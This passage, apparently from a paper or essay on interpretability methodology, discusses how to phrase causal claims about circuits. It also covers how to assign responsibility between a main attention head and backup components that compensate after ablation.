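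*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* reports an even more practical view, that progress in interpretability should be judged by success at well-chosen tasks. It also warns against calling a circuit "the circuit" for a behaviour when an experiment has shown only that it produces the behaviour, since other circuits may produce it too. This mistake is easier to notice when a report states its interventions.

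McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that had the effect in the intact network or to the components that compensate after ablation, and suggest that theories of actual causation might help answer this. In the small model, the main head seems the better answer for the intact run, since the backup contributed nothing. The question is harder for a counterweight that was already pushing against the answer before the ablation. Calling it a backup suggests that it was idle until the main component failed, and we can't say that without deciding which of its values counts as idle.
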